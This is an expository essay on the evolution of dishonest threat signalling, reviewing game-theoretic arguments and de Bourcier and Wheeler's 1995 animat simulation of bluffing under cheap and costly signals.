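# Dishonest Signalling Among Competing Evolved Agents

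## Why rivals might signal, and why they might lie

Animals that compete for food, territory or mates often threaten each other instead of fighting, and some of those threats are false. Biologists who study dishonest signalling want to know how false threats arise and why rivals keep responding to them. The same questions apply to any competing agents whose behaviour evolves. Peter de Bourcier and Michael Wheeler (1995), in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, studied the problem at the University of Sussex using a computer simulation in which animals competed for food and evolved habits of threatening one another. Biologists had by then been arguing about threats for some twenty years, and the simulation is hard to understand without knowing that argument.

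Suppose two animals reach the same piece of food. Each wants the other to leave, but neither wants a fight that could injure both. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, points out that this shared aversion to fighting gives rivals more in common than they first seem to have. It also gives each a reason to threaten, since an animal that drives its rival off with a display gets the food without risking injury. Most disputes among animals end without physical fighting, as van Staaden, Searcy and Hanlon note in *Signaling Aggression* (2011).

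Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species, which would suffer if its members kept maiming each other. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory and computer simulation to show that restraint can benefit the individual animal too. We would expect threats to be accurate if selection had shaped them for the good of the species, but selection on individuals can favour any threat that benefits the animal making it, accurate or not.

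A signal is an act or display that affects another agent's behaviour and that evolved because of that effect (or, in an artificial agent, that training produced because of it). The sender emits the signal and the receiver responds to it; in most contests each rival does both. A mouse that rustles in the grass gives itself away to an owl, but Hurd does not count the noise as a signal because mice did not evolve to rustle for owls. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) apply similar reasoning to a bird's tail. The tail itself evolved for flight and is not a signal, but any extra length that evolved through its influence on onlookers is one.

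A signal is honest when the receiver's response to it suits the sender's true state. A bluff overstates the sender's strength or readiness to attack. Neither term implies that the animal intends anything. Searcy and Nowicki set mental states aside because a false alarm brings the caller the same harms and benefits whether or not it can form an intention.

### Croaks and claws

A receiver would gain from knowing how well its rival can fight and how far it is willing to escalate. Biologists call fighting ability "resource holding potential", and body size is the usual example. Some signals of fighting ability are hard to fake because the sender's body limits them. A small toad cannot croak as deeply as a large one, so the pitch of a croak is a fair guide to the toad's size.

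Competition does not obviously make toads croak more deeply. Male Asiatic toads call much more often in large choruses than in small ones, but the pitch of their calls does not detectably change, according to *Chorus Size Shapes Calling Effort in the Asiatic Toad (Bufo gargarizans)*. This fits the idea of a physical constraint, but it fits equally well with a possibility Hurd raises, that toads may already croak about as deeply as they can before the drawbacks become too great.

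Researchers disagree about how many signals are impossible to fake. A longer neck gives a red deer stag a deeper roar, and neck length is correlated with body size, which is correlated with fighting ability. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues observe in *Honest signalling made simple* that a stag could still grow a long neck without the strength to match. They argue that stags probably don't because the neck's other disadvantages would outweigh the benefit of the bluff. On their account, the only signals that are impossible to fake are displays that directly exercise the quality in question, as an intricate dance exercises agility. Most other signals could be faked, but doing so would harm the signaller more than it helped.

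Almost all signals of intention can be faked. An animal with claws, for example, can raise them whether or not it is going to attack. Some signals of ability, such as strength, can be faked too. Mantis shrimps, which live in small cavities in coral reefs, spread their claws at intruders. Noble mentions in *Tough guys don't dance* that a shrimp whose shell is still soft from moulting can drive off an opponent that would beat it in combat.

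### Why free threats should stop working

Suppose an animal loses nothing by making a threat, and nothing about its body ensures that the threat is true. John Maynard Smith, the Sussex biologist who did most to bring game theory into the study of animal conflict, made the classic argument against such threats, which Searcy and Nowicki explain without mathematics.

In a population where evenly matched rivals threaten honestly, the animal that is readier to escalate makes the stronger threat. Its opponent gives way to avoid fighting a more determined rival. A mutant that always makes the strongest threat, whatever it would really do, wins contests without fighting and leaves more offspring, so bluffing spreads. As bluffers multiply, the strongest threat comes increasingly often from animals that would run if challenged. Receivers that ignore threats now do better than those that retreat from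 all of them, so ignoring threats also spreads. Eventually no animal responds to the threat, and those that make it gain nothing.

Each change in this story happens because a habit's success depends on how common it and its rivals already are, which biologists call frequency dependence. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses a game that shows how this works. When two animals compete for food, each can escalate, fighting until it is hurt or its opponent runs, or it can display and retreat if its opponent escalates. Suppose, for illustration, that the food is worth 40 units of reproductive success and an injury takes away 100. Two escalators each have an even chance of food or injury, so each gets (40 − 100)/2, or −30, on average. An escalator that meets a displayer gets 40 and the displayer gets 0, while two displayers get an average of 20 each.

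A lone escalator among displayers earns 40 a contest while its neighbours earn 20. A lone displayer among escalators also does better than its neighbours, earning 0 while they lose 30. The two behaviours do equally well when animals escalate in 40% of contests, which is the value of the food divided by the loss from injury. Each then earns 12 a contest on average, so selection favours neither.

Such a resting point is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once most of a population uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave the definition in terms of expected pay-offs. Write E(J, I) for what an animal using strategy J can expect against an opponent using I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these conditions holds:

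- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a rare mutant does worse against the majority than the majority does against itself; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the mutant holds its own while it is rare but loses ground once mutants start meeting each other.

An ESS can be a mixture of strategies, as in the escalation game, and a game can have more than one ESS. Maynard Smith and Parker caution that a strategy can only be shown to be stable against a stated set of alternatives. For example, a population of honest threateners might look stable if the analysis leaves out bluffing.

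In 1974, Maynard Smith applied the idea to contests that consist only of display. No one gets hurt, the animal that persists longer wins, and both incur a loss that grows with the length of the contest. If every animal persisted for the same time, a mutant that held on slightly longer would win every contest. But once the loss exceeds half the value of the prize, the average contestant is worse off for taking part, and a mutant that leaves at once does better. The stable solution is for persistence to vary at random, with the probability density p(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V), where V is the value of winning and x is the loss an animal will accept before it gives up. An animal's chance of quitting in the next moment therefore stays the same throughout, so a rival can't use the time already elapsed to predict how much longer the animal will persist.

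Maynard Smith argued that a contestant should not let its display reveal how long it means to continue. If announcements need not be true and the animal that announces the lower limit must retreat, every animal does best to announce that it will never stop. True announcements fail as well. If an animal commits itself to a limit and shows it, its rival can outlast any limit below the value of the prize, and can keep choosing its own persistence at random when the limit is higher. No strategy of announcing is stable against that response. Hurd compares the situation to an auction in which one bidder shows its bid and the other can always go slightly higher.

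The proof covers only contests between equals who cannot injure each other, and evidence from real animals supports it only in part. Maynard Smith cited work from 1968 on Siamese fighting fish, in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end of the fight. Peter Caryl's 1979 review of bird displays, as summarised by Hurd, found that few threats preceded an attack more than half the time. Critics who re-examined Caryl's conclusions in the early 2000s replied that threats do predict escalation, but only weakly. Even a weak prediction may help a receiver that has little other information. Searcy and Nowicki also object that if threats carried no information and receivers ignored them, animals should have stopped threatening long ago, yet signalling is nowhere more common than in aggressive conflicts.

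### The handicap principle

The best-known solution came from the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi in 1975, in his work on courtship. A peacock that survives despite his enormous train has passed a kind of test, so a peahen can take the train as evidence of his quality. Zahavi's general claim, which he called the handicap principle, is that the burden a signal places on its sender keeps it reliable, provided that the burden is heavier for senders who would exaggerate.

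Suppose a fierce threat display burns energy. A well-fed animal can spare that energy, but a hungry one would use up a much larger share of what it had left. If winning is worth the same to both, some displays will be worth making for the strong animal but not the weak one, and a receiver that retreats from such a display is retreating from real strength. If the display handicapped both animals equally, it would be worth making for both or for neither, and a receiver could not tell them apart. De Bourcier and Wheeler therefore require that a given threat handicap a weak sender proportionally more than a strong one. They also require the handicap to be greater than unambiguous communication alone would need.

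The energy a sender spends on a display is a production cost, which it bears whatever the receiver does. Receiver-imposed costs arise when others test the sender's threat, attack the sender or punish it. Raising a claw may take almost no energy and still lead to serious harm for a bluffer whose opponent does not back down.

Many theorists doubted Zahavi at first. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith called the handicap "a purely verbal model" and said he did not understand it. Opinion changed after Alan Grafen published mathematical versions in 1990, although the formal conditions under which costs keep signals honest turned out to be more varied than Zahavi's account suggests. Chisausky and colleagues now defend a handicap hypothesis, that such costs can keep some signals honest, but reject the principle that every costly honest signal works this way.

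### Selection without a score

The ESS models of the day did not allow for information flowing both ways between rivals, or for many receivers picking up the same signal at once, both of which happen when animals forage in groups. De Bourcier and Wheeler therefore built a computer model of simulated animals, called animats, and let the strategies compete there.

Artificial evolution usually relies on a fitness function, a formula the programmer uses to score individuals and decide which ones breed. In Noble's simulation of animal contests, for example, each animat's score was its energy total divided by the number of contests it had been through, and those that scored below the average left no offspring. De Bourcier and Wheeler used no fitness function. Their animats gain energy when they find food and lose it by existing, moving, signalling and fighting. An animat that runs out of energy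 disappears, and one that stores enough produces a single offspring, which inherits its way of signalling except for an occasional mutation.

Selection can act on bluffing through its effect on energy. If bluffing keeps rivals away from a patch of food, bluffers eat more and reproduce sooner, so there are more bluffers in the next generation. If the display uses more energy than the extra food supplies, there are fewer. Frequency dependence also doesn't have to be built in, because a bluff's effect depends on which other animats are within sight and how they respond.

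A simulation can differ from Maynard Smith's argument in how receivers respond to threats. In his argument, threats that carry no penalty for the sender lose their effect because receivers that ignore them leave more offspring. In the first of the two experiments that de Bourcier and Wheeler published in 1995, receivers could not evolve to ignore threats. The value of an incoming threat went directly into the rule that moved the receiver, a larger threat made it more likely to back away, and no mutation could change that. Because receivers in such a world keep responding to bluffs, any check on bluffing has to come from a penalty to the sender. For the second experiment, de Bourcier and Wheeler gave each animat an inherited number that set how much weight it put on the threats of others, and let that number evolve too. Before asking whether dishonest threats will last in any population, then,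 one has to ask whether the receiver's response is fixed or evolves along with the signal.

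## The simulated world of de Bourcier and Wheeler

De Bourcier and Wheeler used the same simulated world for the experiment in which receivers had to respond to threats and the one in which the response could evolve. A bluffer's possible gains and losses in that world depend on how animats feed, fight and decide where to move.

### Between equations and fieldwork

Behavioural ecologists ask what a behaviour contributes to an animal's survival and reproduction, rather than which nerves or hormones produce it. Their mathematical models are often hard to connect with field observations. Wheeler and de Bourcier proposed a way of working between the two, which they called synthetic behavioural ecology, in *The Seventh White House Papers* (de Bourcier, Lemmen and Thompson, 1994), a collection of graduate research from Sussex. The researcher uses what biologists already know to build a simplified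 ecosystem in a computer, and experiments on it to find out what a behaviour does for the animals that have it.

The theorists Alan Grafen and Rufus Johnstone wrote in 1993 that mathematical ESS models of signalling contained very little biology and were probably too simple to apply convincingly to any real case. Field biologists study real cases, but unlike someone running a simulation, they can't decide how fast the food grows back or run the same season twice to see whether it ends the same way.

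Wheeler and de Bourcier pointed to a study of orang-utans as a sign that this could work. Te Boekhorst and Hogeweg had simulated a habitat modelled on Ketambe, in Sumatra, and found that travel parties formed as a by-product of simple foraging habits and the layout of the forest. Further observations in the real forest supported this explanation.

Bruce MacLennan and Gordon Burghardt used artificial organisms to study the evolution of cooperative communication, but deliberately modelled no natural system. They argued that a simulation can include only a small fraction of what goes on in nature, and that a bad choice of what to include makes it irrelevant. Wheeler and de Bourcier replied that every scientific model runs this risk, and that a wrong prediction may only mean that some parameter needs changing. Their reply seems fair, although a model is hard to refute if its makers can adjust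 it after every failure.

Noble and Cliff (1996), in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, sided with those who start from biological theory, and gave de Bourcier and Wheeler's work as an example. They complained that programmers too often tailor a simulation to produce some behaviour and then report that behaviour as a surprise. Noble and Cliff also rewrote MacLennan and Burghardt's program from its published description. Communication evolved again, but when the organisms could learn as well as evolve, their performance improved less than a third as fast as in the original. The difference suggests that program details that seem minor can matter a good deal.

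### From territories to threats

De Bourcier and Wheeler introduced their approach in a 1994 conference paper on signalling and territorial aggression. *How Not to Murder Your Neighbor* (Wheeler and de Bourcier, 1995), a fuller study, begins with animats that could not bluff. Each received reliable information about the strength of the others within range of its senses. The animats developed a collective pattern of behaviour that Wheeler and de Bourcier called minimal territoriality.

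De Bourcier and Wheeler use a definition from biology, in which a territory is a more or less exclusive area that an individual or group defends. An animat only reacts to the neighbours it can see and has no plan to hold an area. But if it keeps driving them away, it ends up feeding where few others feed, which an observer can recognise as a simple kind of defence.

Noble and Cliff's complaint applies here to some extent, though they did not direct it at this work. A designer who makes animats advance on their neighbours and back away from threatening ones has already done much to space them out. Territoriality matters for dishonest signalling mainly because it gives a bluffer something to win. In the game of escalation and display, the winner of each contest took a prize of fixed value. Here an animat that threatens successfully gains a less crowded place to feed, whose value depends on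 how much food is there and which other animats arrive.

Wheeler and de Bourcier then added signals of aggressive intention, which an animat could exaggerate by an inherited amount, and varied the energy that signalling used. They also suggested how this energy use affected territorial behaviour. A short paper in the 1994 collection reports experiments of the same kind.

By their next paper, *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, de Bourcier and Wheeler had revised the conference paper's model of aggression and were starting each run with a random spread of signalling strategies. They repeated the test of signalling costs in this version before turning to receivers.

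### Food, energy and offspring

The animats in this 1995 model live on a flat square, 1000 units on each side, whose edges they can't cross. Each is a disc 12 units wide and can be anywhere on the square, whereas many simulations of the time moved animals between the cells of a grid. A run starts with 30 animats and 1200 food particles, all scattered at random.

An animat sees other animats up to 165 units away and smells food up to 35 units away. Both senses divide its surroundings into 36 sectors of 10 degrees each. At these densities, an average animat starts with about two others in view and four or five particles of food within smelling range.

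An animat displays a threat whenever it can see at least one other animat. Every animat within visual range receives the threat, and the sender receives theirs at the same time. An animat can't see its neighbours' energy or true aggression, so it can judge how dangerous they are only from their threats.

De Bourcier and Wheeler published the following energy gains and costs:

| Event | Effect on an animat's energy |
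|---|---|
| Start of life | 300 units |
| Eating one particle of food | +45 |
| Existing | −1 per time step |
| Moving | −2 per time step |
| Fighting | −100 per time step of the fight |
| Signalling | −0.002 or −0.2 per unit of aggression signalled, depending on the run |
| Reproducing, on reaching 1000 units | −300, which goes to the offspring |

An animat that meets no one and finds no food therefore lasts 100 time steps. One particle pays for 15 more.

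Two animats fight whenever they touch. Both lose energy at the same rate, so the one with more energy can last longer, and skill and size make no difference. Three time steps of fighting are enough to kill an animat that has only its starting energy. The survivor gains nothing except having one fewer rival nearby.

An animat that accurately signals an aggression level of 100, the level at which every animat starts a run, spends 0.2 units per time step on signalling when the signalling cost is low and 20 units when it is high. Existing and moving use another 3 units per time step, so the low cost adds little. Under the high cost, a particle of food lasts the animat only about two time steps.

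An animat that is about to reproduce loses 2% of its energy when it uses 20 units, but one with only 200 units left loses 10%. De Bourcier and Wheeler relied on this difference to meet the handicap principle's requirement.

The animats compete for particles of food. The program adds up to 16 new particles at each time step but never lets the total exceed 1200. The world can thus gain at most 720 units of energy per time step, enough to support 240 animats if they do nothing except exist and move.

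Animats reproduce asexually. An animat that reaches 1000 units produces a single offspring, keeps 700 units and can reproduce again once it has regained the other 300. The program places the offspring at a random point on the plane. Relatives therefore don't tend to live near each other, and most of the animats that a bluffer drives away are not its close kin.

Each offspring inherits a copy of its parent's genes. In the first experiment, these were eight bits that set how far an agent exaggerated its threats. Each bit had a 5% chance of flipping, so about one offspring in three differed from its parent. With mutations this common, a strategy that dies out can keep reappearing, and each time it may spread or be selected against again.

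De Bourcier and Wheeler chose most of these values by trial and error. They acknowledged that they still needed to learn how sensitive the system was to parameters other than the cost of signalling.

### How aggression rises and falls

In this model, an aggressive move is a move directly towards another animat. Each aggressive move raises an animat's aggression by a tenth of its current level, and every other move lowers it by a hundredth. Aggression doubles after seven or eight aggressive moves in a row but takes about 69 other moves to halve. It stays roughly level if about one move in ten is aggressive.

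In de Bourcier and Wheeler's model, a confrontation makes further aggression more likely, and an animat left alone calms down. This was a deliberate break with Konrad Lorenz, who in 1966 had described aggression as something like an appetite that builds up until the animal satisfies it. De Bourcier and Wheeler saw little evidence for that view, and thought it made no evolutionary sense for an animal to become aggressive with no threat to meet and nothing to gain.

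As an animat becomes more aggressive, it becomes more likely to advance on others. Its threats also grow, because the size of the signal is the current aggression level multiplied by an inherited factor. A neighbour can therefore learn from an accurate signal how ready the sender is to advance, but not how long it could keep up a fight, since an animat can be very aggressive while close to starving.

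### Choosing a direction

At each time step an animat moves in one of the 36 directions. The choice is random, but some directions are more likely than others. The probability of moving in direction d is

p(d) = [h·s(d) + a·v(d) + t(o)·v(o) + c] / Σ[h·s(dᵢ) + a·v(dᵢ) + t(oᵢ)·v(oᵢ) + c]

where the sum runs over all 36 directions dᵢ, and oᵢ is the direction opposite to dᵢ. The other symbols are:

- h, the animat's hunger, which falls as its energy rises;
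- s(d), the strength of the smell of food in direction d;
- a, the animat's own aggression level;
- v(d), the proportion of its view in direction d that other animats fill, from 0 to 1;
- o, the direction opposite to d;
- t(o), the threat that it perceives from animats in direction o;
- v(o), the proportion of its view in direction o that other animats fill;
- c, a small constant, set to 1, which leaves every direction some chance.

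The top line is the weight of direction d. The first term draws the animat towards food, more strongly when it is hungry. In their 1994 account, de Bourcier and colleagues calculate hunger as the energy needed to reproduce minus current energy, plus a constant. Applied to the 1995 figures, this gives a newborn a hunger of 700 plus the constant, and an animat about to reproduce a hunger just above the constant.

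The second term draws the animat towards its neighbours in proportion to its own aggression. The third makes it retreat by adding weight to the direction opposite a threatening animat. If an animat senses neither food nor neighbours, only c remains and all 36 directions are equally likely.

Suppose that an animat with an aggression level of 100 smells no food and sees one neighbour, whose threat is also 100. The neighbour fills half of one of the animat's 36 fields of view, as a disc 12 units wide does from about 137 units away. The direction towards the neighbour then has a weight of 100 × 0.5 + 1, or 51. The direction directly away has the same weight, because the threat equals the aggression level. Each of the other 34 directions has a weight of 1, so the total is 136. The animat has a 51/136 (37.5%) chance of moving directly towards its neighbour and the same chance of moving directly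 away.

If the neighbour's threat is 200, the weight of moving directly away rises to 101 and the total to 186:

| Perceived threat | Directly towards the neighbour | Directly away | Any other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 200 | 27.4% | 54.3% | 18.3% |

In the first experiment, a neighbour could signal at most twice its true aggression level, so one with a level of 100 could send a threat of 200. This bluff raised the chance of a direct retreat from 37.5% to about 54%, whether or not the sender was likely to advance.

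Even after the largest bluff, the receiver has a 27% chance of advancing. If it does, its aggression rises by a tenth and it becomes more likely to advance again. Aggression holds steady when an animat advances on one move in ten, and 27% is well above that, so two animats that stay in view of each other tend to grow more aggressive. Their signals grow too, since each signal is a multiple of the sender's aggression. The confrontation can end when one of them moves out of sight, and both then calm down slowly if they meet no one else.

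Distance has little effect on the balance between an animat's pull towards a neighbour and its push away, because a closer neighbour fills more of the view and strengthens both by the same factor. With no food about, an animat becomes less likely to wander off sideways as its neighbour approaches, but the odds of it advancing rather than retreating still depend mostly on its own aggression and the threat it perceives.

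### What evolution could not change

The third term of the movement rule can only add weight to retreat, so animats back away from threats by construction. They can't learn to do otherwise, even after repeated bluffs, because the rule includes no memory of which neighbours have threatened before or what those neighbours did next.

The designers also fixed the range of the senses, how aggression rose and fell, and when an animat signalled. An animat had to signal whenever it had a rival in view. In the first experiment, the only thing that evolved was how much each animat exaggerated its aggression.

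Hard-wiring animats to retreat from threats is a reasonable way to study senders on their own, and many real animals do retreat. But an experiment built this way can't explain why rivals respond to threats. Even in the second experiment, where animats could evolve to ignore threats, no mutation could make a larger threat draw an animat towards its sender, so no animat could evolve to single out a suspected bluffer for attack.

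## What evolves when the receiver's response is fixed

In the first of their two 1995 experiments, de Bourcier and Wheeler let animats inherit different degrees of exaggeration and recorded which degrees lasted. The size of an animat's threat was

S = A + (C/100)·A

where S is the signal, A is the animat's current aggression level and C is its signalling constant, an inherited number from 0 to 100. An animat with a C of 0 always signals its actual aggression. One with a C of 20 signals 20% more than its actual aggression, and one with a C of 100 signals twice as much. An animat keeps the same C for life, but its signals rise and fall with its aggression.

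Receivers treated these signals as true, so an animat retreated from an exaggerated 200 just as it would from a true 200. In this experiment, an animat with a C of 0 is honest, and one with a higher C is a bluffer.

Each run started with random genes, so few if any of the 30 founders would have been completely honest. De Bourcier and colleagues therefore had to compare degrees of honesty, as they explained in an earlier account of the experiment in the 1994 Sussex collection. They sorted the animats into four bands by how much they exaggerated: 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and 75–100%. They admitted that these divisions were somewhat arbitrary, but thought them good enough to show the overall trend.

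The researchers measured a band's success by adding up the energy of all its members, and they plotted the four totals over the first 16,000 time steps. This total depends on both the number of animats and how much energy each one has, so a band with 20,000 units might consist of 50 animats with 400 units each or 25 with 800.

### Cheap threats

At the low setting, an animat used 0.002 units of energy for each unit of aggression it signalled. The plotted run took about 1,600 time steps to settle, after which the 75–100% band was usually well ahead. The 0–25% band was the largest at the start but quickly died out, and mutation brought it back only occasionally and briefly. The 50–75% band rivalled the extreme bluffers once, at around step 8,000, when the 25–50% band also grew a little, but the extreme bluffers soon recovered.

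The most extreme bluffers were by far the most successful band in all of the many runs at this signalling cost. De Bourcier and Wheeler concluded that extreme bluffing behaved like an evolutionarily stable strategy, because mutants that exaggerated less could not re-establish themselves. They also inferred that bluffers could have invaded a population of honest animats. They based both conclusions on observing the runs, not on a proof.

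The outcome is unsurprising because bluffing uses little extra energy. At an aggression level of 100, an honest animat uses 0.2 units on signalling at each time step and a full bluffer uses 0.4. One particle of food provides 45 units, enough to cover the difference for 225 time steps. A fight uses 100 units per time step, equal to the difference accumulated in 500 steps. Bluffing therefore makes up for the extra energy if it wins an animat one extra particle now and then, or saves it from one brief fight.

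### Expensive threats

De Bourcier and Wheeler then made signalling use a hundred times as much energy, 0.2 units per unit signalled. In the run they plotted, the two bands that exaggerated least coexisted. The 0–25% band was slightly ahead most of the time, but the 25–50% band sometimes overtook it, for example around step 12,000. Food was limited, so when one of these bands did unusually well, the other tended to do badly.

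The 50–75% band died out very quickly. The 75–100% band did moderately well for about 4,000 steps and disappeared at around step 7,000. Oddly, the most extreme bluffers outlasted a band that bluffed less, even though their threats carried a larger penalty. This may be due to chance. With 30 founders and four bands, each band starts with seven or eight members on average, so a few unlucky deaths could eliminate one.

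When the penalty for signalling was high, the two least exaggerating bands dominated every run, and the 0–25% band usually led. But de Bourcier and Wheeler stressed that some bluffing was still advantageous. When they raised the penalty much further, hoping to make signals more reliable, the whole population soon died.

At the high energy rate for signalling, a full bluffer with an aggression level of 100 uses 40 units of energy per time step on signalling, twice as much as an honest animat. Suppose a newborn animat with 300 units stays at this aggression level, always has a rival in view and finds no food. Counting the energy it uses to exist and move, it lasts about 13 time steps if honest and about 7 if it bluffs fully. At the low rate, it lasts about 94 steps if honest and 88 if it bluffs fully.

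The same arithmetic suggests why a much higher rate of energy use per unit signalled was fatal. Honest animats also use energy to signal. New food can add 720 units of energy at each time step. At the high rate, that would support about 31 honest animats signalling constantly at an aggression level of 100, or about 17 full bluffers. If the rate were 1 unit of energy per unit signalled, the same food would support only seven honest animats, and a newborn with a rival in view would be dead in three time steps. Real runs were less harsh, because aggression can fall and an animat with no one in view uses no energy on signalling. Still, signalling could use too much energy for even an honest population to survive.

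### How far to exaggerate

Bluffing went to the maximum at one signal cost and stopped well short of it at the other. How far it goes depends on what a sender gains and loses by making a slightly larger threat.

Take the encounter from the previous section, in which an animat with an aggression level of 100 smells no food and sees one neighbour, which fills half of one of its fields of view. If the neighbour's aggression is also 100, the movement rule gives these results for different degrees of exaggeration by the neighbour:

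| Neighbour's C | Signal | Energy per time step at the low price | Energy per time step at the high price | Chance that the receiver moves directly away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 37.5% |
| 25 | 125 | 0.25 | 25 | 42.8% |
| 50 | 150 | 0.30 | 30 | 47.2% |
| 75 | 175 | 0.35 | 35 | 51.0% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.40 | 40 | 54.3% |

Each extra 25 units of threat takes the same amount from the sender but has less effect than the 25 before. Raising C from 0 to 25 increases the chance of a direct retreat by 5.3 percentage points, while raising it from 75 to 100 adds only 3.3. At the high rate of loss, each increase takes 5 units per time step, so it has to bring in an extra particle of food every nine steps to make up for the loss. At the low rate, one extra particle every 900 steps is enough.

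More generally, let G(S) be the energy a sender can expect to gain from a threat of size S, mainly through the food it eats when rivals stay away and the fights it avoids. If each unit of threat uses k units of energy, the sender's net gain is G(S) − kS. Provided that each further unit of threat brings in less energy than the last, the net gain is greatest where G′(S) = k, which is where a small increase in the threat brings in as much energy as it uses.

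The animats' signals could only lie between A and 2A, which leaves three possibilities:

- If one more unit of threat would still bring in more than k at 2A, selection favours the largest bluff available.
- If the marginal gain falls to k somewhere between A and 2A, selection favours a moderate bluff.
- If the marginal gain is already no more than k at A, selection favours a C of 0.

The low-price runs fit the first case. The high-price runs fit either a small bluff or honesty, and the bands are too wide to tell which.

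In Maynard Smith's argument against free threats, the gain from a threat falls to zero as receivers come to ignore it. The animats could not discount threats in this way. The value of a bluff could still change as the population grew or food ran short, but a signal of 200 always entered the receiver's movement rule in the same way, however many signals of 200 had been false.

Receivers also had no way to punish bluffing. Fights carry a heavy penalty in this world, but exaggerating a threat reduces the risk of one because it makes a neighbour less likely to advance. Every animat within range picks up the same signal, so a sender in a crowd can drive back several rivals with one threat. The only deterrent to a larger bluff was the penalty for sending the signal.

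These terms leave little room for stable honesty. For an animat that is already signalling its true aggression, the marginal gain from exaggerating must be no greater than the marginal cost. Because C never changes, this must hold on average over all the situations the animat meets in its life. Even if receivers stopped reacting to increases in threat above some level, animats whose true aggression was below that level would still gain by exaggerating up to it.

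A penalty on exaggeration alone would do better, because honest senders would not incur it. *Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses a game with such a penalty, which depends on how far the sender's message departs from the truth. Raising the penalty per unit of distortion reduces distortion so much that the sender's total penalty falls. De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats did not benefit in this way, because honest threats also became a hundred times more costly. Grafen and Hurd worked out other conditions under which costs can keep signals honest, but the receivers in their games also respond in their own best interest.

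### Gullible receivers elsewhere

The general point also holds without animats. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) studied a game in which the sender's and receiver's aims partly coincide and the receiver may naively believe what it hears. The sender's language becomes inflated, which biases the receiver's action. De Bourcier and Wheeler's first experiment resembles an extreme version of this game in which every receiver is naive.

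Ottaviani and Squintani also found that the inflated messages carried more precise information than messages between fully strategic players. An animat's bluff carries information too, because among animats with the same C, the one that signals more is more aggressive. The receivers err by taking the size of the signal literally.

A simulation by Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, is more biologically realistic. One agent knows whether some condition holds, such as the presence of food or a predator, and can send a signal. The other responds if the signal's strength exceeds an inherited threshold. In the standard version, stable signalling evolved only when a response to a true signal benefited both agents.

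Noble then gave receivers up to one unit of extra energy for having a low threshold, as if the same senses also helped them find food. Signalling now evolved even where responding harmed the receiver and helped the signaller, and the signals were most costly in these cases. Noble pointed out that a low threshold was still the receivers' best policy once the bonus was included, although an observer who didn't know about the bonus would have thought they were responding against their own interests.

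In another version, receivers' thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate. Exploitative signalling evolved here too, when the signaller stood to gain a lot. Noble doubted that this was because receivers hadn't had time to catch up, since in one of the cases he checked the average threshold was about the same as in the standard version.

The experiment with the bonus better shows when a fixed response is a realistic assumption. Real receivers can nearly always evolve, but a response can persist because it is useful for something else. While it persists, senders can exploit it, much as the bluffers exploited the animats' built-in retreat.

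### How strong is the evidence?

De Bourcier and Wheeler's result for signals that use few resources is fairly secure. Extreme bluffers won every run, even though each run started with a mixed population in which the most honest band sometimes had the most members. The result for signals that use many resources needs more careful interpretation.

The animats could exaggerate their aggression but not understate it. When signalling carries a large penalty, an animat might do best by signalling less than its true aggression, but the closest it could get was a C of 0, which is an honest signal. Selection for smaller signals would therefore have looked like selection for honesty. De Bourcier and Wheeler removed this restriction in their second experiment.

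The bands are so wide that an animat that exaggerated by 20% counted as one of the most reliable signallers. The plots therefore can't show whether complete honesty did better or worse than a small bluff. De Bourcier and Wheeler conceded that with such wide bands they could speak of an evolutionarily stable strategy only in a loose, intuitive sense.

Frequent mutation also makes the results harder to interpret. How far a mutation moved C depended on how the program converted an animat's eight inherited bits into a number. If it read them as ordinary binary and spread the values evenly from 0 to 100, the first two bits alone determined the animat's band. Each bit had a 5% chance of flipping, so about one in 20 offspring of parents in the 0–25% band would then have landed in the 25–50% band, and a similar proportion would have moved the other way.

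On that reading, mutation would have kept adding members to the 25–50% band even if bluffing at that level gave no advantage, so the band's survival is weaker evidence of an advantage than the fact that it sometimes took the lead. The 50–75% band would have received just as many mutants from the 0–25% band but still died out, which suggests that selection against heavier bluffing was strong.

At the low price, the same coding would have made honesty harder to test. An offspring of a parent in the 75–100% band could join the 0–25% band only if both of its first two bits flipped, which would happen about once in 400 births. Relatively honest mutants appeared and failed several times, but they may have had far fewer chances than moderate bluffers.

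Total energy is also slightly biased against bluffers when signals take a lot of energy. Bluffers use more of it, so a band of them can hold less energy than an equally large band of honest animats. This can't explain the bands that died out, since they had no members left, but it could explain some of the 0–25% band's small lead over the 25–50% band.

De Bourcier and Wheeler ran the simulation many times and at various prices, but they presented one typical run at each of two prices and described the rest in words, without averages or measures of variation. The two prices differ by a factor of 100, and the marginal argument suggests that the favoured degree of exaggeration should fall gradually somewhere between them. A plot of average C against price would have tested this directly.

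The experiment is even weaker as a test of Zahavi's handicap principle. De Bourcier and Wheeler varied how much energy signals used, but in every run a given signal took a larger share of a weak animat's energy than of a strong one's. Exaggeration might also have declined if every animat had used the same share, because a bluff that takes a lot of energy can lose any animat more than it gains. The animats also couldn't adjust their bluffing to their condition, for example by exaggerating when well fed and stopping when hungry. The runs show that signals requiring more energy restrain exaggeration, but they don't establish that this happened because signalling took a larger share of weak animats' energy.

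### The earlier versions

The 1995 paper was at least the third in which Wheeler and de Bourcier reported that higher costs reduce bluffing. Their 1994 conference paper had examined the handicap principle in an earlier version of the world. In their fuller study of territorial behaviour, they again found support for the principle when they varied the energy cost of signalling.

The account in the Sussex collection uses the same signal formula, bands and prices as the 1995 paper. It apparently also plots the same runs, with the same unsuccessful challenge near step 8,000, so the two should not be counted as independent confirmations.

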